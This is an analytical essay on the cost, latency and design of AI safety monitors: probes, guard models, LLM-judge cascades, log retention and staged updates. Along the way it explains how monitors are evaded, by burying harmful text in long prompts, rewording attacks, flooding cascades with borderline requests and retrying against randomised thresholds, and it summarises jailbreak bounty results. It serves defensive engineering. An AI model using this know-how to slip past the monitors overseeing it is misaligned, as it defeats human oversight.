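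CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of detection rule that could refer to 21 pieces of information when the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never tried to read it. The new update contained a rule that required a particular value for it, so the sensor read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

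The company's checks all missed this. Its tests had used rules that accepted any 21st value, and the program that checked new rules assumed the sensor would supply all 21. CrowdStrike released the update without first trying it on a small group of customers.

The error did more damage because the sensor runs partly in the kernel, where a crash stops the whole computer. A crash in an ordinary program usually stops only that program. Moving more of the monitor outside the kernel would therefore isolate its failures, but it could also reduce what the monitor registers. Toyoda and colleagues found that a monitor in the kernel registers almost every action an AI agent takes.

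CrowdStrike added the missing checks and now releases such updates in stages, pausing to look for problems before each wider release. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. If 1% of the affected devices had received the faulty update first and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Staged release also suits AI monitors, since developers can change a threshold, a list of forbidden words or an LLM judge's instructions without releasing new software. It would quickly reveal a mistake that made a monitor block every request, but it might not reveal one that made the monitor miss attacks, because users seldom complain about missed attacks. Running a set of known harmful cases at every stage can help find these misses. Staging also leaves some customers without new protection for longer, so an urgent update may justify shorter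 pauses between stages.

### How long to keep logs

After a break-in, logs may be the only way to find out what happened. OSV told developers who had used the affected Trivy add-on to search their logs from 19 and 20 March, and LiteLLM's scripts search old build logs for the malicious versions. A company without those logs might have to assume that every system was exposed and replace all its passwords. Staff also need a record of a customer's request to correct the mistake if a false alarm gets the customer suspended.

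But everything a company keeps for an investigation is also there for an intruder to steal. If a service stores v conversations a day and deletes each after T days, someone who copies the whole store gets about

v × T

conversations. At 1,000 a day, that is 30,000 with a retention period of 30 days and 365,000 with a period of a year. An investigation, however, needs records from when the intrusion began. About three weeks passed between the first attack on Trivy and the malicious releases of 19 March, so a project that deleted its logs after two weeks would already have lost the beginning.

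Keeping some records longer than others eases this conflict. The LiteLLM scripts need package names, version numbers and times, which don't reveal what a customer wrote. A company could keep such records for a year and delete the text of most conversations after a few weeks. The long-term record might show that the office agent opened an invoice at 10:02 and sent an email at 10:03, and that the monitor allowed both.

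That record wouldn't show whether the invoice contained an instruction to send the email, so investigators need the text. Keeping only the conversations that a monitor flagged would lose the attacks it missed, which are often the ones that need investigating. It is safer to keep all text briefly, and to keep conversations longer if they were flagged or the agent did something irreversible. Redacting bank details rarely hinders an investigation, but redacting the whole invoice would destroy the evidence of an injection.

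Logs are useful as evidence only if an intruder can't alter them. Someone who took over a LangSmith account could delete whole projects. Langfuse fixed a bug that could record the wrong person as having changed users' permissions. One remedy is to send a copy of important records to a separate system, using a credential that can add records but can't read, change or delete them. An intruder who steals that credential could add false entries but couldn't erase the true ones. The people who run the agent shouldn't control that system, since an investigation may concern their own decisions.

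## What monitoring costs in delay and computation

Even when no logs are stolen and no update is faulty, a monitor makes users wait for its checks and the operator pay for its computation. This delay and expense limit which monitors a developer can run inline, and therefore which harms the system can stop before they happen.

### Where the wait comes from

An outsider can use Khatri and colleagues' delay formula to guess which filter refused a request. A developer can use it to work out how long an ordinary user waits:

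L = T_pf + T_llm + T_rf + 2T_net

In the earlier example, the prompt filter took 0.05 seconds, the model 3 seconds and the response filter 0.2 seconds. With a network delay of 0.02 seconds for each filter, the user waits 3.29 seconds, of which the checks add only 0.29 seconds.

In a chat, though, the response filter adds more delay than that. Without it, the user could start reading as soon as the model had written a few words. If the filter needs the finished reply, the user waits the full 3.29 seconds before seeing any text.

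The developer can shorten the wait by rearranging the checks. For the streaming row of this table, we assume that the model writes its reply in 30 pieces, each taking 0.1 seconds to write and 0.02 seconds to check.

| Arrangement | First text appears | Reply complete | Protection given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks in sequence | 3.29 s | 3.29 s | None |
| Prompt check runs while the model writes | 3.22 s | 3.22 s | The model starts work on harmful prompts |
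| Prompt check first, then streaming with a check on each piece | 0.21 s | 3.11 s | The user may read early pieces before the harm is recognisable |
| Both checks after delivery | 0.10 s | 3.00 s | The user has the whole reply before any verdict |

Running the prompt check in parallel with the model saves little time here because the model takes much longer than the filter. Parallel checking is safe for a chatbot if the system holds the reply until the filter's verdict arrives. An agent might call a tool before then, so the system would have to hold tool calls as well.

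Streaming shortens the user's wait far more. It can also reduce computation, because the system can stop the model as soon as a check fails. Running the filters on the same machine as the model removes the network delays, but the machine must then have room for both.

A probe on the model's activations runs alongside the model, so Khatri and colleagues replace the sum with

L = max(T_llm, T_probe)

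The probe took less than 1 millisecond, while the model typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. If a system holds the first word until the probe has scored the prompt, the user waits less than a millisecond longer, which nobody would notice.

### Measured delays

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports timings for separate guard models and for a probe that shared the monitored model's computation. Three guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per prompt on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a desktop graphics processor (GPU). The probe added about 4 milliseconds.

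The probe ran on different hardware, a laptop RTX 3070, which would make it look slower, and on models with only about 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, which would make it look faster. The gap is probably real, but its exact size is unreliable.

The probe also caught fewer harmful prompts than the best guard models. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught 80% of harmful ones on average, compared with 93% for Llama Guard 3 and almost 100% for WildGuard, another open guard model. But a slower monitor doesn't always catch more. ShieldGemma took the longest, at 90 milliseconds, and caught only 30%.

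In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) compare delays more fairly by running every monitor on the same benchmark. They attached each one to a model with 3 billion parameters and ran 2,000 prompts.

| What runs | Time per prompt | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Model and simplest probe | 30 ms | 6.5 GB |
| Model and most complex probe | 40 ms | 7.0 GB |
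| Model and ToxicChat-T5 (0.78 billion parameters) | 88 ms | 8.0 GB |
| Model and WildGuard (7 billion) | 100 ms | 21.1 GB |
| Model and Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 123 ms | 22.8 GB |

The model wrote only one token per prompt in this test, so the delay from the monitors looks large relative to the total time. Llama Guard 3 added 97 milliseconds, which more than quadrupled the total but would lengthen a three-second reply by only about 3%. The extra memory is harder to dismiss, since a separate guard model occupies it even when no requests arrive.

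A monitor's size alone is a poor guide to the delay it adds. ToxicChat-T5 has about a ninth of WildGuard's parameters but added 62 milliseconds, compared with 74 for WildGuard. On a set of real chatbot prompts, the simplest probe had an F1 score of 74%, compared with 85% for the most complex one. A developer who chooses a probe still has to decide how much delay to accept for better detection.

Monitoring times from different studies shouldn't go into one ranking. Llama Guard 3 took 74 milliseconds in Llorente-Saguer's test and added 97 milliseconds in Meyoyan and Del Corro's. Hardware, prompt length and software can change the result, so developers should time candidate monitors on their own systems with their own traffic.

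### Why a probe needs so little computation

A linear probe needs only two operations per activation, a multiplication and an addition. Cunningham and colleagues work out the cost of a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. They assume 46 layers with 4,096 activations each:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate guard model uses roughly all of its parameters for every token, again with one multiplication and one addition each. With 4 billion parameters, it needs

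2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

or about 21,000 times as many.

The assumed dimensions look wrong for this model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists 62 layers with 5,376 activations each, which would increase the probe's computation to about 667,000 operations. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) supports the larger width, because its probe on one layer of the same model has 5,377 parameters, one for each activation plus a constant. Even with these larger dimensions, the separate model would need about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe.

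The difference in time is much smaller, because copying activations and starting a calculation take time however short the calculation is. Copying can be very quick, though. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports that reading the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model added no measurable delay to a single request, and a 0.067% delay when the model handled eight requests at once. Those figures exclude the probe's calculation.

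All this assumes that the monitor can read the activations of the model it guards. A company that rents a closed model over the internet usually can't. It could run the same text through an open model and probe that one instead, as *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) did in one experiment, but then it has to run the whole second model as well. In Llorente-Saguer's test, a probe that needed its own run of the model took 26 milliseconds instead of 4.

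### How costs grow with the text

Some systems make a guard model reread the whole conversation after every message. For a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, the guard reads a total of 42,000 tokens, although the conversation contains only 4,000. With 40 messages the total is 164,000, so doubling the conversation's length roughly quadruples the number of tokens the guard reads.

In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) call this approach "fundamentally unscalable". Their alternative, built at the security company Highflame, reads only the newest message and updates a compact numerical record of the earlier ones. They report that it takes less than 20 milliseconds on an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre GPU. Their criticism is overstated, because a guard model can store and reuse its computation on earlier messages. Cunningham and colleagues rely on such reuse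 to check a reply repeatedly as the model writes it.

Writing a verdict also takes time, because a guard model has to run through its parameters again for each token. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) uses four tokens as a low estimate for a verdict such as "Safety: Unsafe". A judge that explains its reasoning first may write hundreds of tokens.

Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, checking replies together with their prompts took about 50% more computation than that system, until they reduced the load by screening traffic first with lighter monitors. Monitoring can also raise the bills of customers who pay by the token. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several defences and finds the largest overheads in Llama Guard and in SmoothLLM, which has the model answer several altered copies of each prompt.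 It recommends defences that use fewer tokens, which is sensible only if they catch enough of the same attacks.

### The slowest one percent

The average delay can be low even when a few checks are very slow. Engineers call the delay in the slowest cases tail latency, and often measure it by the time that only 1% of requests exceed.

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a fast safety classifier that converts each prompt into 384 numbers representing its meaning, then scores them. They timed several versions on a T4 GPU. The fastest version on average had a median of 41 milliseconds and a mean of 53, but its slowest 1% of runs took more than 325. They attribute part of the full system's delay to data conversion, uneven scheduling on the GPU and the software's routine clearing of unused memory. These delays can occur without an attacker, but an attacker can also slow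 some monitors deliberately.

The test used only 100 prompts, so the 325-millisecond figure depends on one or two of them. The paper's summary is also too favourable. It reports 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds "end-to-end", but the two figures come from different versions of the classifier, and the time excludes some overheads. The version with 95.9% recall averaged 70 milliseconds in the full test.

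Tail latency matters more when one task needs many checks. If 1% of checks are slow and each check is independent, the chance of at least one slow check among n is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each check independently has a 1% chance of being slow, the chance of at least one slow check is 18% for 20 checks and 87% for 200. In practice slow checks probably come in clusters, because a busy server delays many requests at once.

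The tail also affects how the operator sets a time limit. If a fail-open system stops waiting after 325 milliseconds, about one check in 100 will end without a verdict on an ordinary day. A fail-closed system would block the same share of harmless actions. A longer limit avoids most of these failures but makes the system wait longer when the monitor has stopped working.

### An agent that waits 200 times

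Suppose a programming agent finishes a task in 200 actions of five seconds each, or 1,000 seconds in all. It also waits for a check before every action.

With Ahmed and colleagues' fast classifier, 200 checks at a mean of 0.053 seconds each add 10.6 seconds. Using the median would underestimate the total at 8.2 seconds, because the median doesn't reflect how slow the slowest checks are. Ahmed and colleagues put LLM judges and cloud safety services at 250 to 900 milliseconds per request, which would add 50 seconds to three minutes.

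A judge that reasons at length could take longer still. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, put the average reasoning step in an agent task at 2.46 seconds for a small model on an Nvidia B300, a powerful data-centre GPU. That figure is for an agent's own reasoning, not a safety monitor's, but a judge that reasoned for as long would add more than eight minutes.

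| Check before each action | Time per check | Added over 200 actions | Increase in task time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 4 ms | 0.8 s | 0.1% |
| Fast classifier | 53 ms | 11 s | 1% |
| LLM judge | 250–900 ms | 50–180 s | 5–18% |
| LLM judge with long reasoning | 2.46 s | 492 s | 49% |

The rows come from different studies, so only the large gaps between them are informative. Even the slowest judge may save time if it replaces a human reviewer, because someone who took ten seconds to approve each action would add more than half an hour.

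### When to check afterwards

If the wait is too long, the developer can let the agent continue and review its actions later. The reviewer can then be a slow, careful judge, or even a person, without delaying the agent.

Asynchronous review still requires computation, but it can use less energy. A GPU uses less energy per token when it handles several requests together, although each request then takes longer. When Manohararajah and Thangarasa tested a small model on the B300, going from one user to 16 cut the energy per token by about two-thirds and tripled each user's wait per token. They are developing a rival chip, so their comparisons with it need independent testing, but handling requests together is already standard practice. An operator can get the full energy saving on log review because nobody is waiting for the result.

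The drawback is that the agent keeps working until the verdict arrives. An agent that acts every five seconds will take 12 more actions during a one-minute review of a harmful one. If the agent made a bad edit to a file with saved versions, the operator can restore the file and redo whatever depended on it. But if it paid a thief, the operator probably won't recover the money, though the verdict may help prevent the next payment.

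A rough comparison shows which actions are worth waiting for. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, r the monitor's recall, D the extra damage if the verdict comes late, and w the cost of the wait. Leaving false alarms aside, an inline check is worth the delay if

p × r × D > w

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, the judge catches 80% of those, and each 0.9-second wait for a verdict costs the user one cent. If a late verdict on a bad edit costs $5 in repeated work, waiting prevents an average loss of 0.04 cents per edit, which is less than the wait costs. For a payment with $10,000 at stake, waiting prevents an average loss of 80 cents, so it is worthwhile.

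The developer can therefore choose inline or asynchronous review for each action in a task. If only ten of the agent's 200 actions are hard to undo, the developer can run the 0.9-second judge inline on those ten and review the other 190 asynchronously, which cuts the total wait from three minutes to nine seconds.

Sorting actions this way takes some care. An operator can restore the old version of a public web page, for example, but can't make visitors forget what they read on the new one. Undoing an action also requires someone to act on the verdict while the backup still exists. That labour has a cost too, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* doesn't measure the cost of human review, though it precisely measures the delay from reading activations.

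## Choosing and combining monitors within a budget

A developer who has decided which actions must wait for a verdict still has to choose the monitor that gives it. A careful judge may cost too much to run on every request, while a probe alone may miss too many attacks. The developer can treat this as a small optimisation problem:

maximise recall, subject to

- mean cost per request ≤ B
- delay for the slowest 1% of requests ≤ T
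- false positive rate ≤ F

Another approach is to minimise a weighted sum of the errors, as Kramár and colleagues did for their probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic at 50 and the share of attacks missed at 5. They weighted false alarms on harmless security questions at only 2, because these questions closely resemble attacks and they could accept flagging a few.

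The weights can determine which monitor looks best. When missed attacks had a weight of 1, a probe that missed 92% of attacks in very long prompts scored better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google LLM used as a judge, which missed 6%. The researchers raised the weight to 5 because the monitors were missing too many attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then had the lowest error of any single monitor in the main comparison. Because a weighted total can hide an almost complete failure on one kind of attack, it is safer to set a minimum recall for each kind as well.

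### The two-threshold cascade

Most requests are easy to classify, so a careful verdict on each one wastes money. A cascade runs a cheap monitor on everything and a costly one only on doubtful cases. In the standard design, the cheap stage has two thresholds:

- It clears requests that score below the lower threshold.
- It flags requests that score above the upper threshold.
- It escalates everything in between to the costly stage, which decides.

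If the cheap stage costs c₁ per request, the costly stage costs c₂ and the escalation rate is e, the mean cost per request is

c₁ + e × c₂

The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic is slightly simpler. Its cheap stage can clear or escalate a conversation but can't refuse it. Escalating a harmless conversation costs only some computation, so the cheap stage can have a high false positive rate. It costs about a third as much as the costly stage and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the costly stage costs 1 unit per request, the mean is

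1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

so the cascade costs 43% as much as running the costly stage on everything. The cheap stage accounts for 77% of that.

The saving disappears if the escalation rate rises far enough. If an adversary makes every request escalate, the cost rises to 1/3 + 1 ≈ 1.33, which is about three times the planned cost and a third more than the operator would pay without the cheap stage.

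An adversary can do damage with much less traffic than that. If they control a share a of all requests and get every one of theirs escalated, the escalation rate rises to

(1 − a) × e + a

Attackers who send 20% of the traffic and get all of it escalated raise the share of cases reaching the costly stage from 10% to 28%. The total cost grows by about 40%, but the costly stage has to handle almost three times as many cases as planned, so its queue will probably become a problem before the cost does.

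In a cascade, as in Claude Code's two-pass check, the second stage can't catch what the first stage, which uses less compute, clears. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful requests and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%, and even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 95%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data.

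### Four systems at Anthropic

The first stage uses 77% of the cascade's compute, so even eliminating the second stage's compute would save only 23%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the first stage with a linear probe, which needs almost no compute. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so mean compute falls roughly eightfold, from 0.43 to about 0.055. The final score for each escalated conversation is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the separate classifier.

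With the probe, a flood of escalations would be smaller in absolute terms but much larger relative to the plan, because the cost could rise from 0.055 to 1, about 18 times the planned amount. An operator who had bought only slightly more capacity than the average required would quickly run out.

The paper, published in January 2026, compares this system with three others.

| System | Computation (oldest system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found | Test queries | Weaknesses per 1,000 queries |
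|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 for attacks that drew out detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it worked on at least six of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with the probe and found one such attack, but none that worked on all eight questions.

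The cascade of two classifiers needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, a difference far too large to be measurement error. A factor of three came from using a newer, more efficient version of the more compute-intensive classifier, so adding the less intensive one cut computation by less than half.

The security results are much less certain because the counts are small. If the newest system, the one with the probe, were as weak as the oldest, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries. Assuming that discoveries happen at random, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as strong as the cascade of two classifiers, they would have found one or none almost half the time. So there is some evidence that the newest system is stronger than the oldest, but almost none that it is stronger than the two in between.

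Test conditions also differed among the four systems, which guarded three different Claude models. Before testing the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with marking guides, and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on only some questions. The practice material probably helped testers, but the lower rewards may have discouraged some, so the overall effect is unclear.

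A low count also doesn't mean that few weaknesses exist. Experts outside the bounty programme found general-purpose attacks on the cascade of two classifiers, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The system that used the least compute refused 0.05% of real requests, compared with 0.036% for the cascade of two classifiers. Its improvement over the oldest system depends on which version of that system is used as the baseline. Anthropic's original paper reported a refusal rate of 0.38%, but the version rebuilt for this comparison refused only 0.073%. The system that used the least compute refused about a third fewer requests than the rebuilt version.

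Even an attack that gets past a monitor may give the attacker a worse answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two methods of disguising requests and replies, similar to those that had defeated the oldest system. Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with the other. Recall doesn't account for this loss, which a better disguise might reduce.

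### Google's probes for Gemini

In another paper from January 2026, Kramár and colleagues tested the two-threshold design with a probe as the cheap stage and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the expensive one. Their hardest engineering problem was long prompts. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, so an attacker can put a short harmful request in a huge body of harmless code.

When an attack hides a harmful passage in a long prompt, a probe that averages its scores over all tokens dilutes the passage's score. One such probe missed 99% of these attacks. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution, but gives longer prompts more chances to cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

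The probe the researchers selected averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest window's score. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Training a simpler probe on long prompts worked about as well but was 22 times as expensive.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the LLM judges. Its weighted error in the main results was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which doesn't support the claim in the paper's opening figure that the probe performs better than the judges. The probe did better under the earlier weights, at 0.88% to 1.32%. Elsewhere the researchers more fairly call the performance "comparable".

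A cascade in which the probe escalated some cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either one alone. The probe escalated about 8% of cases according to the main figure, but about 3% according to an appendix for the same setting. At either rate, the cascade costs less than a tenth as much as running Gemini 2.5 Flash on every case. Escalating more cases eventually made the results worse, because the LLM was sometimes wrong where the probe was right.

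The error bars are wide and most overlap, so the results don't establish which combination is best. Much of the uncertainty comes from training. Each probe was the one that did best on validation data out of 100 training runs with different random starting points, and 100 more runs might have produced a noticeably better or worse probe.

None of these designs fully protects against an attacker who adapts to the monitor. When another model reworded the attacks to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. According to work cited in the study, significantly reducing the success of such attacks may be impossible.

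They also warn against assigning requests at random to one of two threshold settings, which an operator might do to meet a budget that falls between the costs of the two. An attacker could then resend a request until it gets the weaker setting. If each attempt has a 10% chance of getting that setting, 20 attempts give the attacker an 88% chance of getting it at least once. Fixed thresholds avoid this problem.

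### Monitors that miss the same attacks

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second monitor adds no protection. In general, if each monitor misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

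m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both monitors. The second monitor then catches fewer than half of the attacks the first one misses, while a developer who assumed the monitors were independent would have expected it to catch 90% of them.

Monitors often share weaknesses because they were trained on the same examples or started from the same model. For instance, two probes that average over all tokens would both fail on long prompts. Attackers also search for inputs that defeat every monitor at once, so monitors may fail together more often on new attacks than measurements on old attacks suggest.

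Cunningham and colleagues looked for this overlap in about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break their systems. They ranked the exchanges by each monitor's score and compared the rankings. The rankings from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those from two separate classifiers, even though all three monitors were trained on similar data. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute.

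This is good evidence that mixing different kinds of monitor helps, but two monitors can produce similar rankings without missing the same attacks. The researchers also chose each monitor's weight using the same attacks they tested the combination on, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should. The bias is probably small for the probe and classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

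The way a system combines verdicts also affects the false alarm rate. If two monitors each flag 0.1% of harmless requests and either can block, the system can block up to 0.2% of them. Averaging the monitors' scores can keep that rate down, but a low score from one monitor can cancel a correct warning from the other.

In a cascade, the expensive second stage checks only the requests that the cheap first stage flags, so using a different kind of monitor there can correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses. One remedy is to also send the second stage a small random sample of cleared requests. In Anthropic's cascade of two classifiers, sampling 1% of cleared traffic would add about 2% to the cost. The sample would catch few of the missed attacks, but it could reveal which kinds of attack the first stage misses.

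### Choosing which cases to escalate

A cascade usually escalates a case to a second stage, which uses more resources, when the first stage's verdict is uncertain. In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue that it should instead escalate when the second stage is likely to improve the verdict. They tested this on recognising high-stakes conversations, and give two examples in which uncertainty is a poor guide to when to escalate.

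In one example, a probe correctly rated a report on a wrist scan low-stakes. The uncertainty rule escalated it to the costly model, which wrongly rated it high-stakes. In the other, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe gave the request a very low score, so the uncertainty rule didn't escalate it, although the costly model would have rated it correctly.

Pona and colleagues define the value of escalating a case as

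v = P_costly(correct label) − P_cheap(correct label)

where each P is the probability that a model gives to the correct label. For the wrist scan, v is −0.95, so escalation does harm. For the question about the car, it is almost 1. A deployed system can't calculate v because it doesn't know the correct label, so the researchers train a second probe to predict v from the activations. The system escalates a case when the prediction is above a threshold.

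The method chooses this threshold with a statistical test. Suppose the developer wants to escalate at most 30% of traffic and accepts a 10% risk of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit. The procedure has three steps:

1. Use one set of labelled cases to discard thresholds that cost more than another without improving the results.
2. Test the remaining thresholds on a separate set, starting with the one that escalates least, and stop at the first that fails.
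3. Among the thresholds that passed, choose the one that performed best on the first set.

The test leaves a margin for chance, so with 1,000 cases in the separate set, a threshold passes only if it escalates no more than about 28% of them. The developer can instead certify a maximum error rate and escalate as few cases as possible. In that mode, the method returns no threshold if none passes.

In the main experiment, a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model could escalate cases to a 27-billion-parameter model. With a 35% escalation budget, the new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the uncertainty rule. The researchers also tried a costly stage that was less accurate overall than the probe. With that stage, the new method gained 6.6 points and escalated only about 35% of cases, even with a budget of 80%. This is an advantage over a rule that always uses its whole budget, because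 unnecessary escalations can cost money and make verdicts worse.

The guarantee held in tests that required at least 80% accuracy with a 10% risk of failure and repeated the procedure on 500 random divisions of the data. The method chose a threshold that fell short of 80% accuracy in 5.6% of the trials, compared with 43.6% for simply choosing a threshold that looked accurate enough on the same data. The tradeoff was that the method found no acceptable threshold in about a third of the trials, and when it did find one, it escalated 45% of cases on average, compared with 21% for the simpler approach.

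The guarantee assumes that future traffic comes from the same distribution as the test cases and that each case is independent of the others. The 500 trials met these assumptions automatically because the researchers divided up the same data each time. Live traffic changes as customers find new uses for a system. An attacker can also deliberately send requests unlike the test cases, so the guarantee doesn't cover such attacks, even though that is where a security team would most want it.

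The test data was also half high-stakes and half low-stakes, while harmful requests are usually rare in live traffic. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. A developer would do better to certify the share of harmful requests missed, as Ray does for judges that check agents' actions. Even a valid budget guarantee covers only the average escalation rate, so the stage that handles escalated cases could still receive too many in a busy hour.

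### Frequent misbehaviour and deliberate flooding

More misbehaviour by agents needn't cause many more escalations. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) studied a cascade for programming agents in which 847 text-matching rules escalate some steps to a more expensive LLM judge. When they raised the share of agent runs that went wrong from 1% to 20%, the share of steps escalated rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. They conclude that the cascade's savings are "robust to the threat environment".

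Their figures closely fit a simple mixture. If q is the share of runs that go wrong, the escalation rate is about

(1 − q) × 25.0% + q × 34.5%

Even if every run went wrong, the cascade would escalate only about 35% of steps. The rate is stable because the rules give uncertain results for almost as many steps in good runs as in bad ones.

But these agents weren't trying to cause escalations. An adversary who learns what kind of text produces a middling score can aim for one at every step, and could push the escalation rate far above 35%. If every step escalated, the cascade would cost almost four times as much as planned. The researchers' conclusion is reasonable for an increase in ordinary misbehaviour, but they didn't test an adversary who deliberately causes escalations.

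Limiting escalations protects the budget but may help an attacker. Suppose a system can review 1,000 escalated cases a day and ordinary traffic produces that many. An attacker adds 9,000 borderline requests, and the system reviews 1,000 of the 10,000 at random. A harmful request among them has a 90% chance of escaping review. If the system fails open, it allows unreviewed requests, including the harmful one. If it fails closed, it blocks them all, including those from many honest users. Per-account limits reduce the problem because the attacker then needs many accounts to fill the queue.

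*StepShield* also shows that a cascade can be worse than the monitors in it.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Detections made in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| Judge alone | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |

The rules settled 74% of steps without the judge, which cut the judge's cost by about three-quarters. But the cascade missed about five times as many bad runs as the judge alone and raised eight times as many false alarms. A two-threshold cascade works only if the cheap stage is reliable when its scores are very high or very low. Anthropic's design avoids the false-alarm half of this problem, because its cheap stage can't refuse anything by itself.

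The last column, the main subject of Felicia and colleagues' research, gives the share of detected bad runs that a monitor flagged at the first harmful step or within the next three. A flag raised before the agent did anything wrong doesn't count. The rules did no better on this measure than a monitor that flagged a random step, which would score 24%. Their high recall was misleading because most of their "detections" were false alarms that happened to occur in runs that later went wrong.

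These results come from only 216 test runs, which language models wrote to imitate real incidents. They also depend heavily on the choice of test data. On a larger set, built from the same templates as the data used to develop the rules, the false positive rate was 18.6% for the rules and 36.4% for the judge. This reverses their order on the smaller set, contrary to the paper's claim that the two sets rank the monitors consistently. A developer who relied on one published false positive rate could easily choose the wrong monitor.

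### A selection procedure

Average accuracy wouldn't have revealed most of these problems. A developer can look for them before choosing a design:

1. Set limits on the mean cost, the cost at peak load, the delay for the slowest 1% of requests and the false positive rate. Set a minimum recall for each important kind of attack.
2. Collect ordinary requests from the system's own traffic, harmless requests that resemble attacks, and known attacks. Add attacks in unfamiliar conditions, such as very long documents, and keep some of every kind for the final comparison.
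3. Run all the candidate monitors on the same cases and record every verdict. Count the attacks that each combination misses, instead of multiplying separate miss rates.
4. Test the complete system as well as its parts. Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs could let attacks through even when the classifiers worked properly.
5. Make every request escalate, and measure the cost and delay. Then switch off anything that several monitors share, such as a server or model provider, and check what the system does without it.
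6. Ask skilled people who know the design to attack it, and repeat the tests after every major change.

In an invented example, a developer has a budget of 0.5 units on average and 1.1 at peak, where running the judge on one request uses 1 unit. The system must also catch at least 80% of each kind of attack. All four candidates meet the limits on delay and false alarms.

| Design | Mean cost | Cost if everything escalates | Known attacks caught (of 100) | Attacks in long documents caught (of 100) |
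|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 95 | 92 |
| Small classifier, then judge | 0.43 | 1.33 | 92 | 88 |
| Averaging probe, then judge | 0.06 | 1.00 | 90 | 10 |
| Window probe, then judge | 0.06 | 1.00 | 88 | 84 |

Running the judge on everything costs too much. The small classifier is the best remaining choice on mean cost and known attacks alone, but it would exceed the peak limit during a flood. The averaging probe is next best on known attacks but almost useless on long documents. The window probe is therefore the remaining option, although it catches the fewest known attacks of the four. If the developer can raise the peak limit to 1.33, the small classifier would catch four more of every 100 attacks of each kind than the window probe.

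## Weighing monitoring against the risks it addresses

The window probe was the best design that fitted the developer's budget, but it might still not have been worth running. The developer also has to compare it with having no monitor and with other ways to spend the money. A rough account for one year can help:

net benefit = harm prevented − cost of false alarms − computation and delay − expected loss from attacks on the monitor

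This is a tool for thinking and can't give a precise answer, because developers can measure only some of the terms.

| Term | How to work it out for a year | What developers know |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Harmful requests × share stopped in time × average damage from each | They estimate the share from test cases and mostly guess the rest |
| Cost of false alarms | Harmless requests flagged × cost of each | They can measure staff time but have to guess how many customers leave |
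| Computation and delay | All requests × cost of checking one | They can measure computation and waiting time well |
| Expected loss from attacks | Chance of each kind of attack × the loss it would cause | They mostly guess |

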